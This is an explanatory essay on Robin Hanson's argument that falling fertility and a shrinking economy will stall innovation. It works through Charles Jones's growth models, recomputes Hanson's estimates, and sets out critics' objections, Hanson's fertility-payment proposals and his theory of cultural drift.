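# Robin Hanson's argument that falling fertility and cultural drift will stall innovation

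## Up to 2022: Falling fertility and the economics of ideas

Robin Hanson is an American economist who argues that falling birth rates will bring technological progress close to a halt. He expects world population to peak soon and then shrink, and the economy to shrink with it. Because a shrinking economy produces almost no new technology, he argues, innovation will nearly stop and will not restart until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later. He calls this gap the innovation pause. The way out, in his view, is human-level AI that can do nearly all human jobs cheaply enough to replace missing workers and researchers, if it arrives before the decline has gone far. Hanson set out this thesis in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In another post there, *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he counts the early arrival of such AI among the "off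 chances".

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. According to his university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, he studied physics and philosophy before earning a doctorate in social science, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of brain emulations. A brain emulation, or em, is a hypothetical working computer copy of a particular human brain that could do that person's work. Because software is easy to copy, a few ems could become a workforce as large as the available computers allow, without any births. Ems would therefore prevent the pause in the same way as human-level AI.

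### How far fertility has fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation replaces itself, is about 2.1 children per woman. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Derek Thompson that the rate exceeds 2 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers (Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*). Because more children die young in poor countries, Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University put the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.2 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

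The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. It was still the newest edition on the UN Population Division's website in October 2026. According to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), world fertility has fallen from 3.3 births per woman around 1990 to 2.3, and population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas with 28% of the world's people. John Wilmoth, the head of the Population Division, put the chance that world population will peak this century at about 80%, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion*.

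Fernández-Villaverde thinks the world has already dropped below replacement fertility. He estimated the global rate for 2023 at between 2.1 and 2.2 (Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024)). He told Thompson that better data might move the crossing to 2022 or 2024, and that fertility fell again in both 2024 and 2025. He and Norrick are slightly more cautious about the date in *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), whose abstract describes humanity as "likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026 (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026)). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects.

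Population peaks decades after fertility falls below replacement because of what demographers call momentum. A couple with one child adds a person to the world today, and the shortfall appears only when the grandparents die. Small differences in fertility also compound over those decades. Fernández-Villaverde says his own projection matches the UN's low-fertility scenario, and that the dispute is now about the second decimal place.

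Recent birth counts fit the lower path better. UN demographers projected 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the country recorded 230,000. Across 37 countries with recent data, Aris reports, births fell 9.3% short of UN projections. Most recoveries in fertility have not lasted. Of the 55 countries and territories in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) with fertility below 1.5 by 2006, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40, but it has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those. The main uncertainty is sub-Saharan Africa, where birth records are poor.

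The choice of projection matters a good deal for Hanson's argument. He expects population to peak in about thirty years, as does Fernández-Villaverde. In the UN's central projection, population peaks in about sixty years and then falls only about 1% by 2100, far too little to shrink the world economy by itself.

### Why growth theory ties ideas to people

The formal economics behind Hanson's worry predates his own calculation, which uses the size of the economy where growth theorists usually use the size of the population. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, did the central work. In a working paper, *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2020) asked what happens to standard theories of growth if population shrinks. Jones (2022) published the finished version under the same title in the *American Economic Review*.

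The theories start from a peculiarity of ideas. Only one person can burn a given barrel of oil, or use a given hour of a surgeon's time, but everyone can benefit from the invention of the mRNA vaccine for COVID-19, an example from a talk by Jones (2021). Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason. Write A for the stock of ideas, N for population and Y for total output, and let

Y = A^σ N

where σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Doubling the number of people doubles output and leaves income per person unchanged. Adding to A raises everybody's income, however many people there are. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and since people produce ideas, a larger population ends up richer.

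In the growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and others, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to population. A constant population then delivers constant growth for ever. Jones and other economists later changed this assumption, because ideas seemed to be getting harder to find. In their semi-endogenous growth models the growth rate of ideas is

g = αN / A^β

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly the search gets harder. If β = 3, then once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate. Lasting exponential growth thus needs a growing number of researchers, and in the long run g settles at the population growth rate divided by β. Jones takes β ≈ 3 from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In the simplest version of the model there is no separate research sector: everyone produces goods and comes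 up with ideas at the same time.

### The ceiling on ideas

Now let population shrink at a constant rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt). Substituting this into the equation for g and separating the variables gives

A^(β−1) dA = αN₀ e^(−ηt) dt

and integrating both sides from time 0 to time t gives

(A^β − A₀^β) / β = (αN₀ / η)(1 − e^(−ηt)).

The growth rate at the start is g₀ = αN₀ / A₀^β. Dividing through by A₀^β and rearranging,

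(A / A₀)^β = 1 + (βg₀ / η)(1 − e^(−ηt)).

As time passes the last exponential vanishes, and the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling A∗:

A∗ / A₀ = (1 + βg₀ / η)^(1/β).

As β approaches zero, this expression becomes exp(g₀ / η), which is the ceiling in the Romer-style model.

A population that shrinks by 1% a year will supply, over its whole future, only as many person-years as today's population would supply in a century. The ceiling on its stock of ideas is exactly the stock that a constant population would reach in that century. The constant population would keep adding ideas after that, more and more slowly but without limit.

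If g₀ = η = 1%, the stock of ideas ends up e ≈ 2.7 times its present size when β = 0, and 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times when β = 3. Jones sets σ = 1, so income per person rises by the same factors. Total output (income per person times population) starts to fall at once in this example, even though each person is getting richer.

Jones uses a slightly more general equation, with N^λ in place of N. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and λη replaces η in the formula for the ceiling. Bloom's evidence fits either β = 3 with λ = 1 or β = 2 with λ = 0.75, and the second pair gives a ceiling of 1.9. The table also includes a slower decline and the time ideas take to get halfway from today's level to the ceiling.

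| Parameters | Ceiling at 1% decline | Years to halfway | Ceiling at 0.5% decline | Years to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, λ = 1 | 2.7 | 97 | 7.4 | 252 |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 49 | 1.9 | 86 |
| β = 2, λ = 0.75 | 1.9 | 73 | 2.5 | 133 |

The article gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years, and around 250 years for β = 0. Those figures match a decline of 0.5% a year, although the example beside them uses 1%. At 1%, progress runs out considerably sooner. With thirty-year generations and no immigration, the present US fertility rate of 1.57 would lead to a decline of roughly 1% a year, so that assumption is not extreme.

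### Empty Planet or Expanding Cosmos

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards level off while the population dwindles towards nothing. In the alternative, the Expanding Cosmos, population and income per person both grow exponentially. The outcome depends first on whether fertility settles above or below replacement. Having slightly more or slightly fewer than two children matters little to a family, but Jones told Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, that for the world it is the difference between "the population growing forever and the population shrinking forever".

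Jones then lets people choose their fertility by dividing their time between work and raising children. Parents value children for their own sake but ignore the ideas those children may later contribute to everyone else. Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who also counts the ideas. In the calibration, which uses β = 2 and λ = 0.75, parents spend an eighth of their time on children and population falls by 0.5% a year. In the planner's Expanding Cosmos, people spend 46% of their time raising children, population grows by 1.16% a year, and income per person grows by 0.43%. The 46% figure is a reason to treat these numbers as an illustration.

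Jones was surprised to find that timing also matters. As population falls and knowledge accumulates, each additional child adds proportionally less to the stock of ideas, so the planner has less reason to want more children. In the calibration, the turning point comes when the growth of ideas has slowed to about 0.1% a year. Society reaches the Expanding Cosmos if it adopts the planner's policy before then, but after that point even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. Under these assumptions, and starting from growth of 1% a year, Jones's equations put the turning point roughly 240 years away.

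The possibility of escape also depends on a convenient assumption about preferences. The parameter θ governs how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and Jones mostly sets it to 1. If θ is 1.5 and the rest of the baseline is unchanged, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and the planner too ends up on the Empty Planet. The Expanding Cosmos returns if ideas matter considerably more for income than in the baseline.

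Sam Kortum, a Yale economist who helped develop semi-endogenous growth theory, questioned how bad the Empty Planet would be. At the turning point, the planner is indifferent between the two futures. In a discussion of *The End of Economic Growth*, Kortum (2022) therefore suggested that economists "may need to rethink our aversion to a slow-growth world".

### What the model leaves out

Jones (2022), in slides for a Hoover Institution conference, described the work as "a study of one force" and not a prediction. Some of the missing forces would delay stagnation. Kortum pointed out that the world makes little use of the talent it already has. With β = 3 and a 1% decline, the ceiling formula implies that if better use of talent doubled the rate at which today's population finds ideas, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to 1.9 times the present stock but would not disappear.

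Education has a similar limit. Better schooling could make up for a falling population indefinitely only if each generation got more out of the same sixteen years in school than the last, and Jones knows of no evidence for such rising returns. Physical capital cannot sustain growth either. A smaller population inherits more machines per person, but machines wear out at 3% to 5% a year or more, much faster than population is likely to fall, so the advantage does not keep growing.

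The model also assumes that people never lose knowledge. Some civilisations lost fundamental techniques as they declined. If ideas decayed at a steady rate, living standards on the Empty Planet would fall instead of levelling off.

Other omissions could overturn the result. Medicine might cut death rates so far that population grows despite low fertility. Groups with many children might become most of the population; Jones cites Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Automation and AI might also take over enough of the search for ideas to keep living standards rising as population falls.

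## 2022 to 2023: Hanson's case that a shrinking economy stops innovating

Hanson wrote about falling fertility twice. In a 2010 post, *Fertility*, he called it a big problem and cited Singapore, whose government had campaigned for smaller families and by 1976 had reached its target of 2.1 children per woman. The rate kept falling despite tax breaks for highly educated mothers of three or more children and up to four years of unpaid leave for government workers, and by 2010 it was 1.1.

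Hanson told the podcast host Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that he then lost track of the subject. He said he returned to it about four years before the interview, when he noticed that standard growth theory implies an end to innovation if population declines. That made fertility "overwhelming" in importance. His publicity page, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, lists a November 2022 podcast about why young people are not having children, and he published the argument about innovation in August 2023, in *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*. A month later, in *Can Govt Debt Solve Fertility?*, he wrote that he had expected exponential growth to continue until a much faster kind of growth replaced it within a century or two, but that he now expected decline.

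### From easy ideas to a shrinking economy

Hanson starts from the claim that most economic growth comes from innovation rather than from adding workers or machines. Two forces set the rate of innovation. People try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, so the remaining ideas are harder. But a richer, more knowledgeable world can pursue ideas more easily.

Growth would have slowed over time if the first force were stronger, and sped up if the second were. Apart from a few jumps to faster growth, the world economy has grown at a steady rate, so Hanson concludes that the two forces roughly cancel. In a typical year the world finds about the same number of innovations, and each one improves a similar share of the economy by a similar percentage.

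The advantage of being rich makes up for the loss of easy ideas only while the economy grows. When the economy shrinks, that advantage fades, but the easy ideas are still gone. Hanson argues that if the economy falls to half its peak, the world will find at most half as many typical innovations per year as it did at the peak.

In October he added a more mathematical version. He assumed that total innovation to date is proportional to all past economic activity. In an exponentially growing economy, the latest year always accounts for the same share of that total, so technology improves at a steady percentage rate. In an exponentially shrinking economy, that share falls towards zero, and the rate of improvement falls with it. If an economy doubled every 24 years until its peak and then halves every 60, the percentage growth rate of accumulated innovation falls to 22% of its pre-peak level after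 60 years of decline, and to 9% after 120 years.

Hanson expects other changes to make the decline worse. Growing economies adopt methods with high fixed costs and low costs per unit, which pay off at large scale. A shrinking economy would have to reverse many of those choices. It would also keep patching complex systems that a growing economy would periodically rebuild. Its workforce would be older and have more retired people to support, and a gloomier public mood might bring more conflict. Hanson counts inherited capital, less congestion and less environmental damage as advantages.

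More capital does not rescue innovation in his model. Start from the equation for output in Jones's model, Y = A^σ N, and replace N with a mixture of labour L and capital C, L^(2/3) C^(1/3). If the return on capital stays constant, capital rises and falls in proportion to output, and the equation simplifies to

Y ∝ A^(3σ/2) L.

This has the same form as before, with a larger exponent on ideas. A falling L still stops the growth of ideas in the long run.

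Hanson argues that innovation would restart only after a recovering economy had grown back to its old peak, and even later if the habits and institutions of innovation had decayed by then.

### How many years' worth of innovation remain

In a follow-up on Overcoming Bias, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, Hanson estimates how much innovation the world will see before the pause. He assumes the economy grows exponentially until a certain date and then abruptly starts to decline exponentially. A real economy would slow down first, so he expects this simplification to overstate the total.

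Let D be the doubling time, the years the growing economy takes to double, and H the halving time, the years the shrinking economy takes to halve. Both start from output Y₀. Over an infinite future, the shrinking economy produces a finite total:

∫₀^∞ Y₀ 2^(−t/H) dt = Y₀ H / ln 2.

In its first T years, the growing economy produces

∫₀^T Y₀ 2^(t/D) dt = (Y₀ D / ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1).

Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

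T = D log₂(1 + H/D).

T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would yield as much innovation as the whole decline. If H = D, then T = D, so an economy that shrinks as fast as it used to grow will produce only as much further innovation as one doubling time of ordinary growth would yield.

Hanson assumes that the economy will switch from growth to decline in 30 years, and he uses D = 23.9 years, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980. If the economy then halves every 30, 60 or 120 years, the world gets another 58, 73 or 92 years' worth of innovation, including the 30 years of growth. In his middle case, the world eventually reaches the technology it would have had in about 2097 if growth had continued.

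Each of these years is the amount of innovation that one calendar year brings at the familiar pace. In the middle case, the decline produces 43 years' worth in total. The first 60 calendar years of decline bring 28 of them, and the next 60 bring between 8 and 9. The innovation pause is the long period after that, when all the remaining centuries together bring about 7.

Hanson chooses the halving times by assuming that the economy shrinks as fast as the population and that a generation lasts 30 years. He wrongly pairs fertility of 1.68 with a halving time of 120 years, which would be right if replacement fertility were 2.0. With replacement at 2.1, fertility of 1.68 halves the population in about 93 years and leaves 85 years' worth of innovation. A halving time of 120 years requires fertility of about 1.77. The table shows his cases recalculated with replacement at 2.1, along with the present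 US rate and a rate close to South Korea's.

| Total fertility rate | Halving time (years) | Years' worth after the switch | Years' worth including 30 years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 120 | 62 | 92 |
| 1.68 | 93 | 55 | 85 |
| 1.57 (United States) | 71 | 48 | 78 |
| 1.48 | 59 | 43 | 73 |
| 1.05 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| 0.8 (near South Korea's) | 22 | 22 | 52 |

The correction makes little difference, because the logarithm dampens the effect of changes in the halving time. The date of the switch matters more, since each year of delay adds a full year to the estimate. If the economy peaked in 60 years, when the UN's central projection has population peaking, and then halved every 60 years, 103 years' worth of innovation would remain. Hanson's claim that the world should expect "no more than a century's worth" therefore depends on an early peak. He acknowledges that population may peak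 later than he assumes, but thinks such changes cannot alter the answer much. Other factors would lower the estimate. Young people innovate more and will be scarcer, and Africa, the last region with high fertility, probably innovates less.

The estimate sets a deadline for any technology that might prevent the decline. Human-level AI is the main candidate, but Hanson applies the same deadline to life extension and artificial wombs. Inventors would have to work out the basic concepts and practical details, bring down costs and get past regulators before the economy had shrunk too far.

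Hanson's result has the same structure as Jones's. If the economy grows at rate g before the switch and shrinks at rate h afterwards, Hanson's formula becomes

T = (1/g) ln(1 + g/h).

Jones's ceiling on ideas, converted into years of progress at today's rate g₀, is

T = (1/βg₀) ln(1 + βg₀/η).

The two formulas agree when g = βg₀ and h = η. Hanson's doubling time implies g = 2.9%, while Jones's main example, with β = 3 and g₀ = 1%, gives βg₀ = 3%. For a halving time of 60 years, both formulas yield about 43 years' worth of innovation after the switch. The match is partly luck, since Jones's other pair of values, β = 2 and λ = 0.75, gives about 60 years' worth.

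In Jones's model, total output falls more slowly than population for a while because income per person is rising. In Hanson's, the two fall together, though he thinks output might fall more slowly than population at first and faster later, as the economy loses its advantages of scale.

### Objections to the mechanism

A reader of *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* objected that the conclusion did not follow from the premises, since an economy half as large that innovates at half the rate is still innovating, only more slowly. Some months earlier, Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, had similarly argued in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (2023) that technological progress slows considerably in an ageing and perhaps shrinking world but does not stop while there are still people. He saw "no reason to panic" about ten billion people living at a frontier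 that still advances slowly.

The reader is right to object to the word "halt", because the rate of innovation never reaches zero in Hanson's model. Hanson gives a better reason for using the word in his October addition. In a permanent decline, all future innovation adds up to a finite amount, and most of it comes early. "Halt" therefore fairly describes the centuries that follow, but not the first few decades.

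Another reader asked why anyone should care about innovation per calendar year rather than per year of human life, since nobody would be worse off if everything in the universe ran at half speed. Hanson's model partly supports this objection, because technology in the model depends on accumulated economic activity. A smaller world therefore goes through the same stages of progress with about the same amount of work, only later. But a world whose output halves every 60 years will produce, in total after its peak, only as much as 87 years at the peak rate, so it never reaches the later stages. Whether that is a loss depends on how much weight one gives to the people who would have lived in them.

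A more practical objection is that better institutions could make up for lost numbers. One reader thought that with much better support for innovators, a world with a tenth of today's population could still innovate more than today's does. Hanson had anticipated this objection, arguing that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success. Under his formula, the gains from such a reform would also be limited. Making an economy of a given size twice as innovative from the start of the decline would have the same effect as doubling H. In the middle case, the decline would then yield 62 years' worth of innovation instead of 43. A tenfold improvement would yield about 112, which is a large gain, but each further doubling adds less than 24 years. Moving more workers into research has the same kind of effect, and can go no further once everyone is a researcher.

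Education could do more if its benefits keep compounding. *Depopulation Fears Are Overblown* describes a 2024 model from the University of Göttingen in which knowledge per person, rather than the number of people, drives innovation. Parents with fewer children invest more in each child, and a year of study becomes more valuable as there is more to learn. In that model, income per person grows by nearly 2% a year while population falls by 0.5% a year. Jones knows of no evidence for such lasting gains from schooling. Kenny is sceptical too, and says that schooling is levelling off in rich countries and that researchers need ever longer to reach the frontier of knowledge. He would rather open research to the many talented people who now have no chance to take part.

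The effect of smaller generations on schooling may also differ between countries. *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects* (Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which falling population growth can raise or lower long-run income growth, depending on how strongly class size affects students' investment in their education and how much people care about future generations.

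### Evidence from shrinking countries

The populations of some countries have already begun to shrink, and many of these countries have prospered. Lianos, Pseiridis and Tsounis (2023) studied 16 from the former Soviet bloc, plus Japan, Italy and Portugal, comparing total output, output per person, unemployment and participation in the labour force between 2000 and 2020. According to Lianos and Pseiridis's summary for a general audience, *Declining population and GDP growth*, total output and especially output per person grew faster than the world average in most of the 19 countries. Unemployment was also more likely to fall in these countries than in the rest of the world. In their statistical model, population size made almost no difference to output per person.

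The sample is a poor guide to a shrinking world. Most of these countries were recovering from the collapse of communism, and Lianos and Pseiridis acknowledge that foreign investment, reorganised firms and new political freedoms probably raised productivity. Many young and educated workers had emigrated and were sending money home. *The Population Paradox* adds that the poorest post-communist countries grew fastest, which suggests they were catching up, and that starting in 2000 leaves out the turmoil of the 1990s. It defends the broader finding by pointing to Japan, Italy and Portugal, which have no communist past. But the populations of Japan and Portugal began to fall only in 2011, and Italy's only in 2015, so for at least half of the period none of the three was shrinking.

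Other comparisons between countries have reached different conclusions. Bradshaw and McDermott (2025) tested nine indices of national performance and found no evidence that ageing or declining populations compromise countries' socio-economic performance. The Center for Global Development found that growth in output per person is on average 0.9 percentage points lower when the prime working-age population is shrinking. Hellwagner and Weber (2024) found that population decline tends to lower productivity, though higher labour force participation and more capital per worker reduce this effect. Unlike Lianos and Pseiridis, they found no fall in unemployment and no significant change in wages.

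The most serious challenge to Hanson comes from a working paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, summarised in NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). Across countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher output per working-age adult in 2020. Across 722 local labour markets in the United States, the same difference in 1940 birth rates was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. Countries with lower birth rates also had faster productivity growth and more patents for labour-saving technology, which suggests that a shortage of workers encourages firms to automate.

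The same researchers found no statistically significant link between birth rates and total output. This bears on Hanson's assumption that the economy shrinks as fast as the population. If scarce labour leads to enough automation, the economy will shrink more slowly than he assumes and take longer to halve. Lengthening the halving time from 60 to 120 years would add about 19 years' worth of innovation.

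None of these studies can show what happens when world population falls. A country with few births can import machines, medicines and software invented elsewhere, and world population more than tripled between 1950 and 2020. If a smaller world population produced fewer new ideas, every country would slow down together, and comparing countries would not reveal it. A direct test would need a long fall in world population, and the last one followed the bubonic plague of the fourteenth century.

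### Paying parents

Hanson's preferred remedy in 2023 was to pay people to have children. In *Win-Win Babies as Infrastructure*, he had argued that babies, like roads and power plants, are a public investment worth borrowing for. But in early September 2023, he argued in *Will Nations Fund Fertility* that governments probably would not find large payments worthwhile. He reasoned that parents have almost always given their children more than they got back, and that a state would face the same poor return. Grown children can emigrate, and a country can import workers instead of raising them. On 22 September he wrote in an added note that the post was wrong.

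He had changed his mind because of government debt. In *Can Govt Debt Solve Fertility?* he put the official US national debt at $33 trillion. Estimates that include promised pensions and medical care ran from $100 trillion to $245 trillion, or roughly $300,000 to $730,000 per citizen. Each new citizen takes on a share of that debt through future taxes. Hanson concluded that the government could pay up to that share for each additional child without losing money. It could borrow the money from investors and hold back part of the payment until the child grew up.

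The plan would also pay for children who would have been born anyway. Hanson would estimate their number by introducing the payments at random times in different places, then reduce the payments accordingly. The reduction would be large. If payments raised US fertility from 1.57 to 2.1, only about a quarter of all births would be additional, so the break-even payment per birth would fall to between about $76,000 and $184,000. Even these figures are too high, because they leave out the cost of the additional children's own schooling, pensions and medical care.

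Hanson has also estimated that fully offsetting a family's costs would take about half of the taxes a child will pay over a lifetime (quoted in *Fertility Roundup 3*). If the government paid that much for every birth and only a quarter of births happened because of the payment, each extra child would cost it about two lifetimes of taxes. The plan can pay for itself only if much smaller payments persuade many people to have children.

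Equal payments would also appeal most to poorer families, whose children pay less tax on average. In *Robust Efficient Fertility*, Hanson therefore proposed giving parents a fixed percentage of the taxes their children will later pay. Parents could sell this right for cash while their children were young, and buyers would pay more for it if they expected the child to earn well. He says this would cost governments nothing at first and leave them better off later. But parents would also receive a share of the taxes paid by children they would have had anyway. With the same rise in fertility, a share above about a quarter would leave the government with less revenue than before.

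Hanson was still promoting the idea in a later podcast, *Robin Hanson (Part Two)*. Critics doubt that money is what keeps people from having children. A contributor to *Fertility Roundup 2* thought that Hanson's related idea, letting children owe their parents a debt, rests on a misunderstanding of how people decide whether to have children. A reader of *Robust Efficient Fertility* doubted that market reforms could solve a fundamentally cultural problem. Hanson himself still forecast decline by default, because large payments had been possible for decades and no country had even considered them.

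## 2023 to 2026: Cultural drift as the cause of low fertility

Hanson doubted that governments would pay parents enough, and he came to think the obstacle was the other sacrifices that higher fertility would require. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that large payments would lead to less of what elites deeply value, such as gender equality, late marriage, long schooling and intensive parenting. He feared that elites would refuse these changes even if the payments cost governments nothing.

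He then asked where such norms came from. He told Ivan that roughly half a dozen cultural trends lower fertility, and that he was puzzled to find so many with the same effect. By early 2024 he had concluded that low fertility is a symptom of a wider problem he calls cultural drift. By this he means changes in a culture's norms and values that selection does not steer towards what helps the culture last. His main essay on the subject, *Beware Cultural Drift*, appeared in the magazine Quillette and is dated 11 April 2024 in his list *My Culture Posts*. He also gave a talk on cultural drift that year at Manifest, a forecasting conference. In an interview about the essay, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he said the discovery had made him less hopeful, because culture looked harder to fix than fertility.

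### Four conditions for cultural evolution

Hanson starts from the view, popularised by the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that humans outdid other animals mainly by copying useful behaviour from one another. Copying works like inheritance. Groups with habits that help them survive will grow and pass those habits on, even if nobody understands why they work, while groups with harmful habits shrink or disappear.

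The habits that work also change over time, so cultures have to keep up. Hanson pictures cultures as a cloud of points that has to follow a moving region where cultures thrive. The cloud can end up outside the region if there are too few cultures, if cultures outside it suffer too little, if the region moves too fast, or if cultures drift too much on their own. In his account, all four conditions were good in 1700 and have since become worse.

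| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | Between one and ten cultures that differ in ways that matter |
| Selection | Famine, disease and war soon punished harmful habits | Wealth, health and peace protect nearly every culture |
| Outside change | World economy doubled in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in about 20 years |
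| Internal change | Too slow to notice within a lifetime | Activists seek change on purpose |

The loss of cultural variety began with nation states. Empires had taxed and conscripted peasants but mostly left their customs alone. From the nineteenth century, governments imposed shared languages, schools and markets, often by force, leaving perhaps one or two hundred national cultures. Over the past century, their elites have grown alike too. Hanson gives two examples. Only Iran permits the sale of organs, and within a month or two of the arrival of COVID-19, nearly every government dropped the usual epidemiological advice and adopted the same new plan. Rutt objected that China, the Islamic world and the West still differ a great deal over religion and the roles of men and women. Hanson accepts that some variety remains but thinks it is far too little. The differences people celebrate, such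 as food, clothes and holidays, hardly affect whether a culture lasts.

Prosperity weakens selection because a rich, peaceful culture can keep a harmful habit for generations. Differences in fertility still favour some cultures over others, but they take centuries to have much effect. Hanson says cultural elites began around 1900 to treat change as desirable in itself, and high schools and colleges brought young people together in movements that pushed for it. He argues that these movements do not choose changes according to whether they help a culture sustain itself, so the changes they win are close to random in their effect on its survival.

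Random change does not easily explain why so many trends lower fertility at once. Hanson's theory partly explains this, since it holds that selection had kept cultures unusually well adapted, so most changes would do harm. A common cause, such as rising wealth or contraception, would explain the pattern more simply.

### Why technology keeps improving

Hanson argues that a world with broken cultural evolution still invents so much because people can try new methods without changing their whole society's norms. One firm can try a new method, and others can copy it if it works. But no couple can change the age at which their society expects people to marry, or how neighbours judge parents who give their children less attention. Such norms improve only when whole cultures differ and the better ones spread. Global integration therefore helps inventions spread but removes the rival cultures against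 which shared norms would have been tested. In *Our Big Oops*, a February 2025 post quoted in Ivan's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes "record rates of innovation in tech and business practices" alongside a failing culture.

He supports this with parallels from biology and business. Members of a species share basic features that change mainly when one species replaces another. Coral reefs, rainforests and rivers divide life into many small species, and Hanson says more of today's life descends from species in these fragmented habitats than from species in large open ones. In industry, most improvement comes from good firms replacing bad ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more. Managers rarely repair a decaying firm's culture, even though they can dismiss almost anyone and could make a fortune if they succeeded. Rutt, who has led two such turnarounds, guessed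 that about a third succeed. Hanson thought even that figure reflected only how often managers declared success.

These parallels make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how strongly it acts on nations. Mormon history comes closer to a direct test. In 1900 Mormons had distinctive family norms and large families. Their church then decided to integrate them into American life, and Hanson says their fertility now runs about 20 years behind everyone else's and falls at the same rate. The Amish, Christian communities that limit contact with the modern world, have kept large families, as have Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews. The contrast is good evidence that isolation protects high fertility, but weaker evidence that a lack of selection produced the low-fertility norms elsewhere.

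### The future that Hanson expects

Hanson compares the decline he predicts to the fall of Rome, and he expects societies to become less liberal as innovation fades. He thinks many countries liberalised because the most successful countries were liberal and the rest feared being left behind, a fear that would disappear once innovation stopped. But people have other reasons to want liberal institutions, and Hanson gives little evidence of how much this fear contributed.

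Population would eventually grow again through insular subcultures, such as the Amish and the Haredim, that have many children and keep most of them apart from the surrounding culture. These groups would lose little by resisting new technology during an innovation pause. Hanson's precedent is early Christianity, as the sociologist Rodney Stark describes it. A thousand people who double in number every 20 years become 33 million after three centuries, which Rutt reckons is about the population of the Roman Empire at its peak.

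The precedent is imperfect because Christians also grew by marrying outsiders and raising the children as Christians, winning converts by nursing the sick during epidemics, and rescuing abandoned infants. Hanson admits that not all of these methods are available today. A group that keeps its distance from outsiders has to depend almost entirely on its own children to grow.

Hanson puts the Amish at 400,000 and says they have doubled every 20 years since 1905. Another two centuries at that pace would bring them to about 410 million, which is a twentieth of today's world population. They would dominate only if everyone else declined. Suppose that the rest of the world peaks at 9 billion in 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project, and then halves every 60 years, as in Hanson's middle case. With t as the number of years after 2025, the two populations are equal when

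400,000 × 2^(t/20) = 9,000,000,000 × 2^(−(t−31)/60).

The solution is t ≈ 225, so the Amish would match everyone else in about 2250, when each group would number a little under a billion. Starting with twice as many people, for instance by counting the Haredim too, would bring that date forward by only 15 years.

The projection depends heavily on how many children stay in the community. With generations of 25 years, about five children per woman must stay for the population to double every 20 years. Six births per woman would be enough if 85% of the children stayed. If only half stayed, the population would take about 49 years to double, and the wait would lengthen from 225 years to about 400. A group of several hundred million might also find it much harder to stay apart than a group of 400,000. Hanson expects the successors to grow rich, trade widely, form a single culture and decline in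 turn, but this could happen before they dominate the world.

Ivan raised a related doubt, suggesting that modern civilisation might survive by recruiting the children of fertile groups. He pointed to Israel, where people move from strict communities to more moderate and secular ones, and to European cities, which survived for centuries on migrants although more people died in them than were born. Hanson agreed that defectors might delay the decline. But he argued that once the large, rich culture that attracts them has shrunk, people who leave the Amish will have nothing comparable to join, and being less strict than the Amish will not make them inventive.

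### Is replacement a problem?

In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic on the forum LessWrong asked from whose point of view drift is a problem. The critic argued that if fertile groups replace a culture that fails to reproduce, selection is working as it should. Hanson worries about losing things such as liberal values and technology, but these are losses by the standards of the present culture. The critic thought Hanson could simply warn that illiberal groups have more children and will take over, without any theory of cultural evolution.

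Hanson agreed in the comments that the worry is about losing things people now value. He said the outside view is meant to show them that their culture is under threat. Romans who liked their culture, he wrote, should have wanted to prevent Christianity from replacing it. His reply largely concedes the critic's point about values. The theory may still help diagnose the problem, since a society that treats low fertility as an isolated fault will look for different remedies from one that expects other norms to go wrong too.

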